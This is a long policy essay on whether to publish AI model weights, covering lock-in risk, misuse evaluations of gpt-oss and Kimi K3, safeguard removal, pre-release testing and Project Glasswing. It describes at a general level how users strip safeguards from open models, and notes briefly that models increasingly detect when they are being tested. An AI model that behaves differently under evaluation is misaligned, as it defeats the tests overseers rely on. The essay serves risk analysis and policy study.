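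A ruler who controlled such a system would meet most of the conditions for lock-in, because subjects could not organise in secret and no rival would be strong enough to interfere. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of these remedies, not that they are desirable overall. To limit abuse, he suggests a system that works only with the consent of several independent parties. This safeguard would last only as long as those parties stayed independent, and AI systems loyal to a single leader could make a later ruler much less dependent on anyone's consent.

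Opponents of open weights don't have to accept the Panopticon. Withholding a few models is a far smaller step, and they can argue that it makes mass surveillance less necessary. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that because developers' usual controls fail for open models, the only defence anyone has proposed resembles global surveillance, which could itself lead to authoritarian lock-in. The post still opposes regulating open models now, because they are one of the few checks on the leading companies.

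The post quotes a contrary view from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects closed AI to be so far ahead by 2028 that an "army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists who used an open model, though he said he was not confident of this. If he is right, open models would add little danger because of the same gap in power that makes others fear lock-in. Whoever commanded that army could find dissidents as easily as terrorists.

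Keeping models closed also doesn't address Type 2a, where the danger comes from the few actors who hold the capability. Bostrom notes in passing that an AI police force able to crush any resistance could remove a ruler's reasons for keeping the population alive, though he thinks such a ruler would often have less reason to kill them.

### Could a catastrophe bring about lock-in?

Supporters of open weights want to prevent concentrated power, but a disaster blamed on a published model might lead to it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warn that "one misuse could end openness altogether". After such an attack, governments would probably crack down on download sites, hosting companies and anyone who releases models. A few licensed companies, closely supervised by the state, might then be the only legal suppliers of advanced AI.

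Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs had ruined several great cities, the public would strongly support the Panopticon and jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that built such a system in a panic might also include fewer safeguards than one that planned it in calmer times. But his prediction is part of a thought experiment, and he offers no survey evidence or historical case of a free society making such a choice.

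The history he cites elsewhere in the paper is more mixed. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and the state kept control of the technology. But the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy failed, and no world government emerged from the fear of nuclear war. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States required laboratories with dangerous germs to vet their staff. Both responses tightened central control over a particular technology, but Americans kept the ability to change their government. However, none of these events killed 15% of humanity, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster on that scale.

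Governments may act before a disaster happens. In June 2026, the US issued an order against Anthropic after reports of a narrow way around one model's safeguards, although there were no known victims.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this argument requires. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 10% if developers withhold a dangerous model. Publishing it lowers the chance to 8% if no catastrophe follows, because more people can resist a would-be ruler, but a catastrophe raises it to 30%. If *p* is the probability that publication causes a catastrophe, the chance of lock-in after publication is

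8(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 8 + 22*p* per cent.

This is below 10% only if *p* is less than about 9%. If governments responded more moderately, and a catastrophe raised the chance of lock-in to only 15%, publication would reduce the overall chance of lock-in for any *p* up to about 29%. These thresholds count only lock-in. Anyone who also counts deaths from a catastrophe would accept only a much smaller *p*, and would need evidence of how much danger a release adds.

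## How much danger do released weights add, and can safeguards survive release?

Whether publishing a model makes lock-in more or less likely depends partly on how likely the release is to cause a catastrophe, and that depends on what attackers can already do without it. A model that repeats facts from a biology textbook adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and follows six steps:

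1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models, for example from search engines and ordinary software.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Estimate the extra harm that open models cause.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against that extra harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

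Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two threats, with very different results.

| | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | Automated bug-finding programs | Photo editors and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Several layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites that take images down |
| What open models add | No known successful use by criminals | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person, and there are known victims |
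| New defences | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Difficult, since the models run on a laptop or phone |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six is enough to establish that open models add risk, though their conclusions may still be correct. Some of the graders worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the group's verdict on sexual images went against those organisations' interests.

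The procedure isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers. The conclusion about software flaws also depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not change the balance between them. Models have improved greatly since February 2024, so that conclusion needs new evidence.

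### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous it could become by making it as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is little help in judging the risk when users can alter the model. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on compute, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

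In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It answered written questions very well but was far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

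The alterations made little difference to hacking ability. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any hacking test, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably get caught trying this on a live system.

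OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). However, Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public.

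This study may have overstated or understated the danger gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and a more determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI designed most of the tests, set the threshold and made the release decision. However, Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

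The result is also more than a year old. OpenAI had already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. Open models trail closed ones by months, so a downloadable model of similar ability was probably not far off.

### How the baseline moves

Once a developer publishes a model, the next developer can measure the added danger of its own model against that one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts score models for danger from 0 to 100, the best open model scores 40, and society can cope with scores up to 60. If each developer may publish a model that scores up to 4 points above the best existing open model, the sixth release can reach 64 without any developer breaking the rule.

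This has begun to happen with hacking. In the simulated network attack that UK AISI / CAISI ran in July 2026, Kimi K3 got clearly further than GLM-5.2. Now that anyone can download K3, releasing another equally capable model would add almost no further hacking risk.

Özcan and colleagues therefore call OpenAI's comparison with existing models a "moving target". Keeping the baseline fixed at 40 wouldn't work either, because the second developer to publish a model scoring 44 adds very little danger. Marginal risk is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release one model, but a government deciding how much danger to allow needs to know the total risk. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to look at absolute risk too.

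The baseline can also fall if it includes closed models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 partly because attackers can sometimes trick a closed model into helping them. But OpenAI can improve the filters around o3 or retire it, and it can't do either to downloaded copies of gpt-oss. A release could therefore add danger a year later even if it added none at first.

### Novices in a laboratory

Someone using a model to make a virus would also need to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do this work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched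 off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a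 typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

AI was less useful than its test scores suggested. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

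So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They found evidence against a very large effect on single tasks, but couldn't rule out a moderate one. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything that might attract suspicion.

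The trial fits the procedure for marginal risk well because it compared AI with the internet rather than with nothing. None of the models had open weights, but open models probably matched most of them within months. A novice with a downloaded model in early 2026 might therefore have got roughly as much help as the novices in the trial. The trial doesn't show how much Kimi K3 would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist, who could spot its mistakes.

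### Hacking tests of Kimi K3

The strongest evidence that open models are becoming more dangerous comes from hacking. In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessors concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real company would be a harder target.

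An attacker might still prefer K3 to a stronger closed model. The assessors switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. Someone without special access therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and whose developer can see the requests, and a weaker one that will comply and can be run privately. The measured capability gap makes K3's marginal risk look smaller than it is.

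In October 2026 Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If this is right, K3.1 Pro adds less danger than it otherwise would have. But K3 is still public, so attackers can keep using it.

### Misuse on record

The best-documented harm from open weights is their use to make synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making these images. Open release made a clear difference, because the developer of a closed image model can block such requests. These crimes do terrible harm to their victims but don't threaten society's ability to change course, so they are a reason to restrict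 some image models whatever one thinks about lock-in.

The record for text models is less clear. Casper and colleagues say that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found versions trained specifically for malicious tasks. Özcan and colleagues mention hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. Some people will download them to write violent fiction or test the security of their own computers, so the number of altered models is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

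Evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks comes largely from companies that run closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to these companies' security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups are using AI tools in real operations. Nobody can compile a similar record for every copy of K3 or GLM-5.2. If attackers used closed and open models in 100 attacks each, and investigators discovered 50 of the closed-model attacks but only 5 of the open-model ones, closed models would look ten times as dangerous despite equal use.

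The known cases therefore can't establish whether attackers use open or closed models more. They do show that keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after training. Casper and colleagues think that, with enough data and effort, users can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make this difficult. Since one user can publish the altered model for everyone else, a safeguard for an open model has to withstand the most determined user.

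A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In one of the main studies of this method, Casper, O'Brien and their colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats, and that models trained this way resist attempts to teach them the subject from a few examples. Filtering the data took less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

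OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut some of its other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way.

Casper and colleagues suggest that such differences come from the details of the filtering. So far, removing a whole field of science from the training data seems to work, while removing a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness, doesn't. Filters also have to handle many languages and trillions of words, and a developer may not learn that they failed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

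### Modules that a developer can delete

A newer method lets a developer train one model on everything and delete its dangerous parts afterwards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the research company AE Studio with help from Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. The developer builds a network with a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology.
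2. Ordinary text trains the core. When the text is about virology, training always changes the virology module but changes the core only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module. Much of what the network has learned about virology disappears with it, and the rest of its abilities remain.

Roland and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text about that subject, compared with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 in virology means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. Developers want scores near 1 in the subjects they are keeping and low scores in those they are trying to remove.

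Researchers first trained small models on children's stories and treated some topics as sensitive. The modular model scored 0.95 on the sensitive topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. The researchers then used real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in a rare programming language. One modular model matched five separately filtered models at about a fifth of the training cost.

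The modules did much better than filtering when labels were missing, which matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the filtered models still scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for the modular model. A module that has specialised in virology also seems to absorb most of what the network learns from unlabelled virology text.

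Roland and colleagues also tried to teach the models the missing subjects with a small set of examples. The modular model resisted this about as well as the filtered ones, while a method for erasing knowledge after training lost most of its effect. But the researchers expect an attacker with much more data or compute could partly restore even knowledge that filtering had kept out.

The researchers have not yet shown that the method would make a frontier model safe to publish. Removal worked better as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once, and one result at 5 billion parameters was anomalous. They tested how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with an attack, and they didn't study the later training that teaches a model to follow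 instructions. So far they have only proposed that developers could delete dangerous modules before publishing weights.

Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no clean way to remove a dangerous skill that overlaps heavily with a useful one. Vaccine research needs some of the same knowledge as biological weapons, and the problem is probably worse in hacking, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack on its systems because GLM 5.2 was able and willing to analyse attack code. A published model without that skill would be less useful to both criminals and their victims, while the developer could keep the complete version for itself. Removing virology from published models would do little to help anyone seize power, but removing hacking skills could leave most people less able to defend their computers against anyone whose models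 still had those skills.

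## Who is delayed when a model is withheld, and do partial releases do better?

Removing hacking skills from a published model slows both criminals and their victims, and so does withholding the whole model. The companies that signed the open letter of July 2026 argued that broad access helps defenders. Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of a best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wants developers to test models before release rather than assume either answer.

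### Anthropic's position

The greater of Amodei's two fears is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant here, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. This is a fear of lock-in, with a foreign state holding power instead of an American company or president.

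His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have harmful goals. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier in this respect, because developers can't easily apply safeguards, watch use or withdraw the file. But he thinks a ban on their use by American businesses would address neither fear, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports three other measures:

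- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Amodei argues that without American chips China can't build more powerful models than the United States.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow and brings them within a few months of the American frontier.
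- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should pass compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment dangers. Amodei says China would have to take part for this to work. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

The first two measures would most affect Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish many of the strongest open models. Anthropic's policy would therefore probably lengthen the lag and reduce the supply of new open models, even though it does not ban the use of existing ones. It would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

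### Three groups and how long they wait

Amodei's biology example concerns what happens after a capability has spread. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey examines the earlier period, when a developer withholds a model and people look for an equivalent. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain a small piece of software have few of these options, so withholding the model could delay them more.

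Commey gives each group a constant rate at which it finds an adequate substitute. For well-resourced attackers the rate is 0.95 a year, so their average wait is 1/0.95 years, or about a year. Ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70 a year and wait about 17 months on average. The chance that a group with rate λ still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once, so it helps a group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still lack a comparable model. The table shows how much capability publication adds for each group, where 1 is the model's full usefulness. Casual attackers wouldn't bother to find a substitute, so their substitution rate is about zero.

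| Time since the decision | Well-resourced attackers | Ordinary defenders | Casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | about 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | about 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | about 1 |

Defenders gain more than well-resourced attackers at every date, but the difference never exceeds about 0.11, and casual attackers gain nearly everything. So Commey doesn't treat the result as a case for release. The value of release depends on how much harm casual attackers would do and how much protection defenders would build.

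The table also assumes that the model is equally useful for attack and defence. After one year, defenders gain more than attackers from release only if the model is at least e^(−0.25), or 78%, as useful to them as it is to attackers. If Amodei is right about biology, the model would be far less useful to defenders in the first year. If it were half as useful to them, they would gain 0.25 and attackers 0.39.

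Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey calls his values illustrative. In one of his counterexamples, defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, and release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. He also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. In practice the substitute is often another company's open model, which reaches every group on the same day, as Kimi K3 did on 27 July. Attackers and defenders would then wait about equally long, and casual attackers would have a substitute too, so one more release would matter less to all three groups.

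### When release beats control

Commey compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under its own control permanently, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights with safeguards (a defender-first window), publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none. He scores each policy by adding up its benefits and harms over time, discounting future ones by 35% a year, and subtracting a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

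In a simplified version, immediate release beats permanent control once attackers find substitutes fast enough. Let *H* be the total harm that well-resourced attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Withholding the model prevents only the part they would have done before finding a substitute, which is 0.35/(λ + 0.35) of *H*. At a rate of 0.95 that is 27%. Let *G* be everything else that release brings, meaning better defence and wider use, minus casual misuse and irreversible losses. Release is better when

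*G* > *H* × 0.35/(λ + 0.35), or equivalently λ > 0.35 × (*H*/*G* − 1).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 100. If *G* is 30, release is better, because withholding prevents only 27 units of harm. If *G* is 20, withholding is better unless the attackers find substitutes at a rate above 1.4 a year, which means in under nine months on average. If casual misuse and irreversible losses are large enough to make *G* negative, withholding is better however quickly the well-resourced attackers find a substitute.

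To compare all four policies, Commey ran a more detailed version with his starting values and then with 2,048 other combinations of values.

| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then release with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% | Fairly high casual misuse |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | Moderate casual misuse, fast attackers |
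| Permanent control | −1.46 | 18% | Severe casual misuse, slow attackers |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | Very little casual misuse |

Each policy is best under some conditions because each handles casual misuse differently. When there is hardly any misuse, safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users. When there is a moderate amount, safeguards do more good than harm, since Commey assumes they deter 62% of it and make the model only 13% less useful to defenders. When there is more, delaying publication is justified, but defenders still gain enough from eventual access to justify publishing. Permanent control is best only when misuse would be severe and well-resourced attackers would take a long time to find a substitute.

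The shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Commey tried. Permanent control came out best 32% of the time when he widened the range and 8% when he narrowed it. With his starting values, the best window was 1.7 years, but he limited the window to two years and warns against reading its length as a recommendation.

Three of his assumptions matter especially for lock-in. In his starting values, open release carries a one-time penalty of 0.38 or 0.52 because nobody can recall the weights, but permanent control carries no penalty for the chance that a government captures the developer. When he varied that second penalty, permanent control came out best in 26% of cases at the low end and 13% at the high end. Anyone who thinks lock-in is likely would therefore reject his starting values.

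The 62% figure for safeguards also looks optimistic, because one skilled team can remove them and publish the altered model.

Commey's main results assume that people can use published weights immediately. A small hospital can't do that with a model that needs 64 chips. When he added delays to his starting case, immediate release beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than attackers did.

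### Forms of partial release

Developers have more options than the four Commey scored. Partial releases differ in what society can still decide later and in who decides.

| Form | Options it keeps | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Stopping or extending access until the weights are public | The developer, sometimes with a government, chooses the defenders |
| Tests before release | Refusing to publish a model that fails | Whoever writes the tests and sets the pass mark |
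| Release after a fixed delay | Time to prepare, and a guaranteed public copy later | The developer sets the date, and after that nobody controls the model |
| Access for several independent parties | Withholding the model from the public while others can check the developer | Whoever picks the parties, and each party that holds a copy |
| Release according to risk zones | Every choice up to publication | The developer, which puts its own model in a zone |

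### Project Glasswing

A defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

He assumes that defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5). With an attacker rate of 0.95 per year, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. If defenders needed two years on average (μ = 0.5), it would succeed 26% of the time, and even an unlimited window would succeed only 34% of the time.

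The best available test of this idea began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or run important software. Help Net Security reported that it later expanded the project to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic argued at the launch that the model's abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June it expected other companies to release comparable models within six to twelve months, according to the legal-data company HaystackID.

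Finding flaws proved easier than getting maintainers to patch them. When the project began, over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. The table tracks the company's own scan of open-source software. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of the company's dashboard preserved by Openwall (2026), a host of security mailing lists. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, Anthropic (2026).

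| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

After almost seven months, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. At Commey's rate of 2.5 a year, defenders would have patched about three quarters by then, though the comparison is rough because many reports arrived late in the period. A patch also protects only the people who install it.

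The bottleneck is the number of people available to check and patch flaws. By November, outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, so those reports may include false alarms. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had too many bad AI-written reports to read, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

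VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, disputes the figures. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, 15 of them since September. That month, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, suspects that nobody at Anthropic reviews the ledger carefully enough. On either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

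The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 92% as critical or high in severity and maintainers only 51%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, according to VulnCheck.

Organisations that could fix their own code got more out of the head start. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, equal to about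 7% of the more than 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found. The partners' data come from only 33 organisations.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" after the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that the company withheld the details and asked for trust. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable, but it leaves the project's largest numbers unchecked by outsiders.

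How long the head start lasts depends on the attackers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, a month after Glasswing began. In October, the best open-weight models were still six to seven months behind in hacking, so an open model as good as Mythos Preview could plausibly appear around the end of 2026, while most of the reported open-source flaws remain unpatched. The head start was too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source code, but it was probably better than none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days, so maintainers would have to work faster.

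These results also weaken the letter's argument that broad access helps defenders. Publishing Mythos Preview would have helped organisations outside the programme repair their own code, but it would also have let many more people find flaws without adding people to fix other people's code. Glasswing can't show which effect would have been larger, because Anthropic never published the weights. After the window, the company released Fable 5 as a hosted service with filters, so it could still withdraw the model.

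Very few people hold that power. In October Anthropic created three levels of access for security work. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the second adds authorised test attacks, and the third removes most remaining restrictions for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and bank transfers. According to CNA, Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the third group, so a ministry in a country that has quarrelled with the US might not be admitted.

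Anthropic also holds a list of about 33,000 possible software flaws that it has not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Many will turn out to be false alarms or harmless. But the list would be valuable to anyone who wanted to break into a rival's computers, whether they stole it or ordered the company to hand it over.

### Tests before release

Compulsory tests, which Amodei wants for every sufficiently capable model, would let most models through and stop the rest. They have to be good at spotting danger. Take again the invented model that would bring 10 units of benefit, with a 20% chance of 100 units of harm. Suppose a quick test catches a share *c* of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Publishing every model that passes is then worth

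0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *c*) × 90 = 8 − 18(1 − *c*).

This is positive only if the test catches more than about 56% of dangerous models. Nobody knows whether current tests catch that many, and they are getting harder to run because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Tests also have to cover every developer. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how each company tested by its own rules in 2025. Anthropic put extra protections around Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, with minimal constraints. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but no common test existed to find out. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set shared thresholds and coordinate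 across borders, since people can download an open model anywhere.

A government that sets the pass mark also gains power over the companies it tests. In June the US government shut down Fable 5 over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, and there was no published standard the company could have met beforehand. A test with public criteria that institutes in several countries could run would be harder to use against one company. It would also be slower, and the countries would have to agree on the criteria.

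### Release after a fixed delay

A developer could promise to publish every model's weights a set time after launch. Nobody would then have to decide who deserved access, and users would know they would eventually hold a copy that no one could revoke. The time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. It was 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 11 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

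The effect of a delay depends on what other developers publish in the meantime. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, a developer that waits a year will probably publish a model that other open models have already overtaken. The release would add little danger or protection. If every developer waited a year, open models would trail by at least that much and be a weaker check on the leader.

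A developer that commits to a fixed release date also can't act on anything it learns in the meantime, so the delay only gives defenders time to prepare. If the commitment allows exceptions, someone has to decide when they apply, and that person has the control that the fixed date was supposed to remove. Commey would tie release to what defenders have achieved, such as tested patches and support for organisations that can't write their own. Under that rule, the Glasswing results would have been a reason to wait longer.

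### Access for several independent parties

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought worry that whoever controls the best AI could stage a coup, so they want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. These could include a legislature, courts, auditors and rival companies, so that a president or chief executive would not be the only person with an AI able to plan strategy or find hidden loyalties in other AI systems.

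Sharing of this kind keeps the number of users small. If 20 institutions each let 50 people use a model, only 1,000 people can use it, and probably none of them would want to cause a catastrophe.

Much depends on whether the parties receive the weights or only a service. A legislature that uses the model on the developer's machines can lose access through a single order, as Mythos users did in June. If it holds a copy of the weights, nobody can cut it off, but the copy can leak, as Meta's first Llama model did. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with ten parties and 45% with thirty.

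The parties must also be independent enough to resist the person they are supposed to check. Ten American agencies that answer to the same president provide little protection against that president, so the list would need institutions in other branches of government and probably in other countries. Each would also need its own chips. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for science. Only verified researchers could download a model, as is already the case with some medical databases, and others could use it in closed test environments without getting its weights. Research credentials suit that purpose, but university researchers are poorly placed to stop a coup. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

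### Release by risk zone

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai combined several of these forms in one framework. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model maliciously. The developer publishes the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers, or offers it as a service while it continues to evaluate the weights.
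- Red: the model crosses a danger threshold. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it, so before release they have to modify it as an attacker would and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They should test again after any important change in its training data, tools or form of release. A model stronger than any closed one should get an outside audit, while one far behind the closed frontier needs only a light check.

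The thresholds depend on how well society can cope with misuse at the time, so the same model could be in the yellow zone while thousands of known flaws await patches and in the green zone after maintainers have fixed them. This makes the framework more flexible than a fixed delay but harder for outsiders to check, because the developer makes the combined judgement without a formula. The framework is also voluntary. It leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

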